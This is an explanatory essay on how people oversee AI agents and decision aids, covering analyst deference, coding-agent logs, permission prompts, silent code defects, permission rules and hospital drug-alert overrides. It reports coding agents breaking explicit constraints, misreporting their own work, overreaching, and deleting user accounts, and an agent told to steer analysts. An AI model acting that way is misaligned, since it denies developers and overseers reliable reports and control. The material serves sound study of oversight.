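Expertise mattered more in a study by Ma and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science assessment that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress to break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output. Experts could spot invalid answers in the assessment,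 but a defensible option contains no error to spot, which may be why expertise gave so little protection in the cooperative's analysis.

### When neither option is wrong

The four analytical decisions have no correct answer, so we can't calculate a hit rate (the share of bad recommendations that people reject) or a false-alarm rate (the share of good ones they reject). Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance has the same limitation, because it usually assumes that each decision has a correct answer. Greubel and colleagues also chose at random which fund their chatbot promoted, but one fund was always worse, so they could identify the investors who had followed bad advice. In contrast, an analyst who switches from yield per hectare to yield per unit of cost may be no worse off.

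The override rate here measures the agent's influence. A rate of 50% would mean that the agent had none, and a higher rate would suggest that people were deliberately opposing it. This benchmark depends on the agent's preference being set by a coin flip. An ordinary agent's preferences are fairly stable, so analysts who happen to share them could think entirely for themselves and still never override it.

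It is unclear how often the agent's goal conflicted with the analyst's. The agent's goal was to persuade the analyst to favour an assigned option, and the analyst presumably wanted to give the board a sound answer. Those goals conflict only if the other option would have served the board better, which depends on whether the cooperative was shorter of land or of money.

When a question has no correct answer, one way to judge advice is to compare it with the user's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which each participant had three AI advisers built from that person's values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third only the reasons. Participants saw all three respond to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask. By this standard, an override is justified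 when the advice goes against what the user cares about, and people may have grounds to distrust an adviser that reaches the right decision for reasons they reject. Applying this standard to the cooperative would require asking the board about land and money before the analysis began.

### Was it sensible to follow the agent?

There is a good case that accepting the agent's suggestion was reasonable. The participants knew statistics but were new to farming, both options were acceptable, and the agent gave honest reasons for the one it favoured. Someone with no preference between two sound methods can sensibly take a colleague's suggestion and spend the time on something else.

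The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But according to 新智元, the eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. The group was also small, and the 55% represents only six analyses. Even if the benefit is real, it came from competent coding and statistics, which an agent could provide without favouring a particular measure of productivity.

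This defence is weakened because most participants would apparently have followed the opposite advice just as readily. A juror who hears only one barrister's closing speech learns little about who should win, even if every sentence of it is true. An analyst who knew that a coin flip had set the agent's preference could still use its arguments, but would have no reason to treat the preference as a considered opinion and would probably ask for the case against. None of the participants suspected that the preference was assigned, and those who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

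So they may have been reasonable to defer, given what they knew. But the board still got an analysis that depended heavily on coin flips, when it had presumably wanted an analyst's judgement about its own situation.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants could recall most of their decisions accurately. When justifying those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

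These numbers support only limited conclusions. Analysts asked why they chose a method will naturally give a reason rather than say who suggested it, and people repeat arguments they find convincing. Some arguments for difference-in-differences are standard in textbooks, so a few participants would surely have used them without an agent. The question about ownership concerned the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was smaller and may have been zero. The near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain in these ways, because it shows that some analysts adopted the agent's wording as well as its conclusion.

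Experts have also misjudged what influenced their decisions when no AI was involved. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

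In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, data scientist Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A signature on a recommendation also gives an incomplete picture. Organisations treat it as evidence that somebody exercised independent judgement, but Herdagdelen and colleagues think that evidence is becoming less reliable.

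### Many analysts with the same agent

Because the coin flips differed between participants, the agent pushed different analysts in different directions. An ordinary agent would tend to push them all the same way. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions, and that the decisions are independent of one another. Each of the 16 possible combinations would then appear in about 6% of analyses. If the analysts all use the same agent and accept its preference 86% of the time on each decision, the agent's preferred combination appears in 0.86⁴, or 55%, of analyses. A board that commissioned ten studies could expect five or six to use that same combination, and might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

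According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus and say it could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. The 55% is probably too high for everyday use, though. It would hold only if an agent's ordinary preferences influenced people as strongly as those it is instructed to argue for, and the trial didn't test that.

The 91% figure also understates how much agents vary. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and economists answered the same causal questions. The two groups' median estimates were similar. The agents' estimates differed substantially from run to run, although the economists produced more extreme values.

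*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisited a project in which many teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy. The human teams' estimates had varied with their beliefs about immigration, but two coding agents given an anti-immigration belief barely changed their estimates. This steadiness can protect a result from the user's politics, but it also removes some of the variety that readers could use to judge how much the result depends on the analyst.

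That steadiness may not hold for every kind of instruction. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given personas with opposing beliefs reported different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. Each agent explored several analyses and tended to select a final one that agreed with its assigned belief. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may therefore be able to bias the work of everyone who uses it, including people who have never seen those instructions.

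Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% had adopted a coding agent, although 81% had tried chatbots in their research. Adoption was higher at top universities, so agents could affect influential research before they become common elsewhere.

### Measuring and reducing deference

Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent had explicit instructions to take a side, and that they tested only one task, with synthetic data. Just under a third of the participants had worked as analysts for two years or less. People who had worked with the same cooperative for years would probably have firmer views about land and money, and the agent might sway them less.

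The researchers call for ways to measure deference and to help experts recognise it. Their own design is one such measure. An organisation could randomly assign an agent to argue for one of two acceptable options and see how far its analysts' choices follow the agent's. In live work this would let random assignment influence real decisions, so it would be better to use practice projects and staff who have agreed to take part in such tests.

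*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can replay an agent's choice of analysis but not a human's, which makes an easier check possible. An organisation could run its agent on a project many times with no analyst involved, record what it usually chooses, and count how often the same choices appear in its analysts' reports. A close match would not prove that the analysts deferred to the agent, since they might have the same preferences, but it would identify decisions worth testing by randomly assigning the agent's preference.

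To reduce deference, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents point out when a decision is a matter of judgement and give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering one. The trial gives a rough idea of how much asking first might help. Among participants who had already taken a side, about 93% kept it when the agent agreed and 40% when it disagreed. The agent's preference made a difference of 53 percentage points in this group, compared with 72 across all the analytical decisions. People who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than those who have to be asked, so asking everyone would probably reduce the agent's influence by less than these figures suggest.

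Analysts can also leave fewer decisions to the agent. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that how a task is framed can shift which analysis an agent chooses, and that the shift may shrink if the user states exactly which effect to estimate. If the board had asked for yield per unit of cost, the agent would have had much less room to argue for hectares.

Herdagdelen and colleagues want organisations to decide which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time to make them. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner would also want to know how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. For the cooperative, that means 16 versions of one calculation, which a coding agent could run and set out in a table. The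 board could then see which versions meet its threshold and decide whether it cares more about land or money.

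## Programmers supervising coding agents

Programmers usually begin by telling a coding agent what they want, whereas the farming cooperative's analysts often had no view on a decision until the agent offered one. Programmers therefore have grounds to object when the agent does something else, and many object in writing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on a command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

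Tang and colleagues looked for two kinds of misalignment. An agent is misaligned with a developer's instructions if it doesn't do what the developer explicitly asked. For example, one developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. An agent is misaligned with a developer's intentions if it acts on a plausible reading of the request that isn't what the developer meant. Another developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that keeps loading items as the reader scrolls, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

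A language model read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then gave each episode one or more labels for what had gone wrong.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
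|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The first row is the clearest case of misalignment with instructions, and the second is the clearest case of misalignment with intentions. In 44% of the episodes in the second row, the developer had left something important out of the request.

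Faulty code is an ordinary error, since the developer and the agent both need code that works. But when an agent breaks a developer's constraint, the cause may be a conflict between their goals. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for correct code and finished tasks because these are easier to measure than obedience to constraints and honest progress reports. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per user message, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. This trend is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

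Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust in the agent. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, the agent kept changing a login system's configuration in ways that deleted the existing user accounts. The developer swore at it, recovered what they could by hand, and told it to stop making changes and only plan.

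The logs show a fix in only 9% of episodes, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. Of those fixes, 91% came after the developer pushed back, 6% from the developer taking over, and 3% from the agent correcting itself. An episode enters the data only if the developer objected or made a correction, so cases where an agent repairs its own mistake before anyone complains are usually missing. The 3% figure therefore doesn't mean that agents rarely correct themselves.

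### Problems that leave no trace

A developer who dislikes the agent's code can delete it and write something better without mentioning it in the chat. Tang and colleagues exclude these silent rejections because the logs contain no evidence of them. They point out that some problems are more likely to go unrecorded than others. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores a rule, but they often fix small bugs themselves, so the table probably understates how much faulty code the agents wrote.

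Problems that nobody noticed are also missing. The first pass extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and the second discarded 13,778 of them. In about 39% of the discarded cases, the model had flagged something the agent did although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Many of these were presumably false alarms that reflected the model's own standards for how agents should behave. Others may have been real departures from the request that the developer either missed or undid without comment, but the conversation would read the same in each case.

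An earlier analysis of about 6,000 command-line sessions, which Tang and colleagues cite, gives some idea of how much could be missing. Only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the versions developers finally saved. The rest includes code developers silently rejected, but also code the agent replaced on request and code for features someone later dropped.

Some supervision also happens before there is anything to reject. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers restricted what the agent could do before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the results. Only the last two are likely to produce overrides. A developer who blocks access to the customer database and spends ten minutes agreeing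 on a plan may have nothing left to override, and the log will then show as few overrides as that of a developer who wasn't paying attention.

### Counting how people step in

A single override rate is a poor fit for an agent that works through dozens of steps, because the person isn't accepting or rejecting just one recommendation. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several measures instead in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They asked 20 people to do 20 tasks each on ordinary websites with an agent that people could pause or replace at any moment. They defined an intervention as an unbroken run of steps that the person takes.

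intervention frequency = interventions ÷ all steps

intervention intensity = person's steps ÷ agent's steps

handback rate = interventions after which the agent resumes ÷ all interventions

Suppose someone asks the agent to buy toothpaste, and the session takes 20 steps. The agent takes the first six. The person then spends two steps choosing a brand, and the agent takes another six. The person solves a puzzle in one step to prove they are human, the agent takes two more steps, and the person takes the last three, including the payment. In total, the agent takes 14 steps and the person takes six, across three interventions.

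- Intervention frequency is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15.
- Intervention intensity is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.
- The handback rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, because the agent never resumed after the third intervention.

(Huq and colleagues also use "intensity" for the person's share of all steps, which would be 30% here.)

A second shopper lets the agent take 14 steps and then does the remaining six alone. The intensity is again 0.43, but the frequency is 0.05 and the handback rate is zero. Unlike the first shopper, who kept working with the agent, the second gave up on it or perhaps preferred to pay without its help. Huq and colleagues combined the three measures with how late in the task people stepped in, and found four styles: some participants rarely intervened, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over near the end and kept control.

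None of these measures includes the reason for an intervention. In the toothpaste session, the user corrected the agent's course by choosing the brand, but solving the puzzle only helped the agent continue. Participants in the study intervened for both reasons, and also to fix mistakes. They often hadn't specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. In these cases, the user's goal may not be explicit enough to conflict with the agent's until the user overrides it.

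### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. Users could turn on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

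Interrupting the agent is a substitute for approving its actions one by one. A person who approves every action can stop a bad one at the permission prompt and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can only stop the agent while it is running. This is why experienced users can seem to trust the agent both more and less.

Suppose the agent starts to go wrong in 10 turns out of 100. A new user declines five of the bad actions at the prompt and interrupts the agent in the other five turns. An experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts the agent in nine of the ten turns. The experienced user has a higher interruption rate, 9% compared with 5%, but stops one fewer mistake.

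Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the company also notes that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, since they chose to keep using the product. Many interruptions weren't corrections. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

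The choice of denominator can even reverse the trend. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each message from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, and each message from an expert about twelve. If novices interrupt in 5% of turns, that is one interruption per 100 actions. If experts interrupt in 9% of turns, it is 0.75 per 100 actions. (This is only an illustration, because the report on expertise rated people's knowledge of the task, whereas the interruption figures depend on how many sessions they had completed.)

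### A dangerous command among routine ones

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People probably have firmer opinions about plans. In the sessions Anthropic analysed for its report on expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Permission prompts are usually about how to do it, such as whether to run a particular command.

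Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate could be right. To test whether people would stop a bad one, Anthropic used a planted fault, a known bad output placed among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

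The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked.

Anthropic published these results in its announcement of the feature they support. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The announcement gives hit rates but no false-alarm rates from the same experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have a perfect hit rate. Still, a reviewer who misses six out of seven clearly dangerous commands provides little protection, even if people are somewhat more careful with their own projects.

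The ordinary approval rate would barely change if users caught every dangerous command. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are dangerous and that users reject 3,000 of the 100,000. At the testers' hit rate, about 14 of those rejections stop a dangerous command. If users caught all 100 and treated the other prompts as before, they would reject 3,086 prompts, and the override rate would rise from 3.0% to 3.1%.

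### Code that passes its checks

Anyone who reads the prompt carefully can recognise a clearly dangerous command, but faulty code can be much harder to spot, especially when it passes its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because reviewing everything an agent writes is difficult and slow.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent when its code passes the checks but is wrong. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges or building attendance lists. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers told them that these checks covered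 only basic functionality.

Two of each person's tasks came with correct code, and two came with code that visibly failed the checks. The code in the other two had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

| Task | Silent defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
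| Tags | Listed "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status, even if another was more recent | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
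| All | | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4.13 |

Participants rated how confident they were that their final code met every requirement. Only one person in twelve fixed the defect in the Conflicts task, but average confidence was higher than in the Tags task, where half succeeded. In 34 of the 43 attempts where people left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

To explain how people could be so confident and so often wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that "oversight" can mean:

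- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code, running examples or asking questions.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the defect and fix it.

Behavioural oversight was nearly universal. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 attempts they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 they looked for a problem related to the task's requirements, and 35 of these produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. People recognised what that evidence meant in 30 attempts and fixed the defect in 26. (Two more fixed it by other routes.)

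In the billing task, a participant can be active and still not produce the evidence they need. Suppose a participant suspects that the code handles cancelled charges badly, and tests it with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled one of $25. The test is sensible and relevant, but the faulty code and the correct code both return $40. If the participant had entered a charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the correct total would have been zero and the program would still have returned $40. A log of the first session would show a person who thought about the requirements, wrote a test and ran it.

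Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't necessarily help. The agent can write a good test, but a user who doesn't know what the test covers can't tell which requirements remain unchecked. One participant who did better noticed that the task's example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and found that the code failed.

Programmers who caught the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They didn't type faster or move the cursor more, so counting activity would be a poor way to identify them. Some were presumably reading or thinking, although finding and repairing a defect also takes time.

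People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Participants who gave themselves high ratings throughout didn't necessarily check more than those who gave themselves low ratings.

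Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so the habits of experienced Claude Code users may not reflect skill.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They ran extra checks in 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second, so a count of checks would not have shown the improvement. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. The feedback probably helped, but participants had also had more practice by then.

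A visible failure may make people more attentive for a short time. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

These silent defects were errors, since the agent had no goal of its own for them to serve. They were also unusually easy to define, because each broke a written requirement. A developer who missed one would have had no reason to complain, and Tang and colleagues' method would have found no misalignment in the session.

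### Rules written in advance

If people approve prompts by habit, they could instead set permissions before the agent starts. Claude Code lets users write rules for this, and by June 2026 nearly half of its active command-line users had created one that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested simpler rules in August 2026 on 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request (overreach), such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

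One group approved or denied every action. A second group had to decide only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The other eight actions ran automatically. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

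| | Approve every action | AI model flags actions | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Needed actions blocked | 6% | 3% | at least 3% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

(The last figure for needed actions counts the 11 out of 385 that "never" rules blocked, and leaves out any that people denied at a prompt. The time for the third group includes writing the rules.)

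People who wrote rules faced about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but they also blocked less overreach, by 20 percentage points after adjustment (with a margin of error of about 12 points). The difference between the rule writers and the group with the AI model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some of the third group after the random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without those people.

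The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 instances of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and users approved 133 of them.

That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% among people who approved or denied every action. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because a participant who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, didn't see those prompts. But this can't explain why the group with rules blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment wasn't designed to show why people with rules approved more, and participants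 in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Three of the four categories contained both needed actions and overreach, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing needed. But people could not have known that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

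Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake either. Yan defined overreach by what the user had asked for, and people can welcome something they didn't ask for. Across the three groups, participants approved 90% of the prompts about calling the airport to confirm the flight. The cases in which people went against their own earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether they would want an assistant to do each of several things automatically, after asking, or never. In the group with rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that they had said should never happen.

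The developers in Tang and colleagues' logs had a similar difficulty with instructions, because they often discovered what they wanted only when the agent did something else. Yan proposes basing rules on such discoveries. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for messages to anyone else.

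## Doctors who override most warnings and miss a failing diagnostic AI

Inattention produces a low override rate in one job and a high one in another. A programmer who clicks through a coding agent's permission prompts without reading them will approve nearly everything. When a doctor does the same with drug warnings, each click sends the prescription through despite the warning, so the doctor will override nearly all of them.

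When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order for allergies, overdoses, duplicate prescriptions and interactions with the patient's other drugs. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes such software at a hospital in Baltimore. A warning window interrupted the doctor, who could click "Override" to place the order or "Erase Order" to drop it. If a doctor ordered warfarin for a patient who already took it, was allergic to it and was on another drug that interacted with it, three warnings appeared in the same window in identical type.

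Doctors in Rotterdam complained that their software gave too many useless drug warnings, and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. These complaints led to an early review of the problem, as van der Sijs (2009) recounts in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review, first published in 2006, covered 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug warnings. The main exception was warnings of serious overdoses, about a quarter of which they overrode.

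### Correct warnings that don't help

The designers of a warning system and the doctors who use it weigh mistakes differently. A system that doesn't warn about a dangerous drug combination has failed at its main job, so designers tend to make it flag every combination that might do harm. A needless warning has little effect on the designers, but it takes some of the doctor's time and attention. The doctor also has to consider things the software may not account for, such as whether a better drug exists or whether this patient has taken the same pair for years without trouble.

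A warning can be accurate and still not help. For example, the software may warn a kidney specialist that ciclosporin is risky alongside other drugs that harm the kidneys, which the specialist already knows. This is a mild goal conflict. The designers and the doctor both want safe patients, but they disagree about how large a risk must be to justify an interruption.

Other warnings serve a different goal. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital about the warnings they found most troublesome. A notice that the pharmacists' checking deadline had passed ranked first, followed by a warning that the hospital would be paid less because the prescription contained seven or more drugs. The government set that payment rule to discourage doctors from prescribing too many drugs, so the warning may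 serve patients indirectly. Doctors could easily tell whose interest the warning served, because its text mentioned the payment.

### Checking whether an override was right

A doctor may override a warning about a drug because they decide that the benefits outweigh the risk, and arrange to monitor the patient. Another may override the same warning because they didn't read it or clicked the wrong button. Heeding a warning can also be a mistake if the patient needed the drug. To tell these cases apart, researchers review the patients' records and judge each override.

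In one set of outpatient clinics, doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 warnings, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy warnings and warnings about patients' kidneys at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Among inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings appropriate, but only 2% of overrides of kidney-related warnings.

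*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary care providers who overrode interaction warnings most often, and found that 68% were appropriate. Even providers with very high override rates can therefore be making mostly sound decisions. The other 158 overrides put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Reviewers in different places also disagree about which overrides are inappropriate. In two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95% of all warnings, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that reviewers judged allergy overrides inappropriate more often than any other kind, the reverse of the outpatient result. The allergy records may have differed in quality, and the reviewers may have applied different standards. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025)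 pooled studies of interaction warnings in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found an override rate of 79.8%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the 44 included studies examined what happened to patients.

### Two wards with a 90% override rate

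*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 warnings about drugs whose warnings doctors frequently overrode, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 warnings with the same share of relevant ones, and that doctors should heed every relevant warning and override the rest.

| | Ward that reads its warnings | Ward that clicks at random |
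|---|---|---|
| Relevant warnings heeded | 70 | 7 |
| Relevant warnings overridden | 3 | 66 |
| Irrelevant warnings heeded | 30 | 93 |
| Irrelevant warnings overridden | 897 | 834 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99.7% | 92.7% |

The first ward lets three dangerous prescriptions through and the second lets through 66. (A hit here means overriding an irrelevant warning, so the hit rates are 97% and 90%, and the false-alarm rates are 4% and 90%.)

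Reviewing a sample of overrides would not reliably expose the second ward. Nearly 93% of its overrides were appropriate because nearly 93% of the warnings were irrelevant. A reviewer has to look at the relevant warnings, including those that doctors heeded, and count how many they overrode.

The review by van der Sijs includes a study of warnings about doses for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all the warnings and 48% of the correct ones. If between 36% and 39% of the warnings were wrong, as the review suggests, doctors must have overridden practically all of those, so they could evidently tell correct warnings from wrong ones to some extent.

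The same review mentions a proposal that doctors should override no more than 40% of warnings, and notes that its proposers gave no reason for the figure. In the imaginary wards, a perfect doctor would override 92.7%. A doctor who followed the 40% limit would have to heed 600 of every 1,000 warnings, at least 527 of them irrelevant, and might cancel hundreds of drugs that patients needed.

Most overrides do no harm. In three studies in the review, adverse events, such as drug reactions, followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden warnings. Two of these studies assessed whether heeding the warning could have prevented the event. One found no preventable events, and the other found them after 0.8% of overrides.

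### What happens when hospitals cut warnings

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which doctors who get too many warnings, or too many irrelevant ones, dismiss even important ones. In the Japanese survey, 55% of 150 doctors said they sometimes dismissed warnings without examining them. Yet 76% found warnings useful, and 39% said one had helped them prevent a critical prescribing error. Only a quarter of the hospital's doctors and dentists replied, so those with the strongest views may be over-represented.

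An override rate can't establish that doctors are fatigued. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, the number of warnings, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues reason that fatigued doctors would override all types of warning at similar rates. If the rates differ greatly, doctors may be misjudging one type, and rewording it could help more than removing others. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in how often doctors respond appropriately, compared with a known starting rate.

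Knight and colleagues tested whether fewer warnings would make staff more attentive. Their hospital turned off all interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. The share of orders that triggered any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But staff paid no more attention to other types of warning. On orders with a single warning, they accepted 7.7% of duplicate warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

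Acceptance of interaction warnings did rise, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but this could have happened without any change in behaviour. Suppose that staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and that three-quarters of the warnings were intermediate, which is roughly the share the hospital expected to remove. The average before the change would be

0.75 × 1.5% + 0.25 × 3.9% = 2.1%

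and removing the intermediate warnings would raise it to 3.9%. Meanwhile, the number of orders that staff erased after a warning fell from 3,249 to 2,884 over five months, although they placed slightly more orders. The acceptance rate improved while the warnings stopped fewer prescriptions. (The records don't show whether those prescriptions were dangerous, or whether staff placed some of the erased orders again later.)

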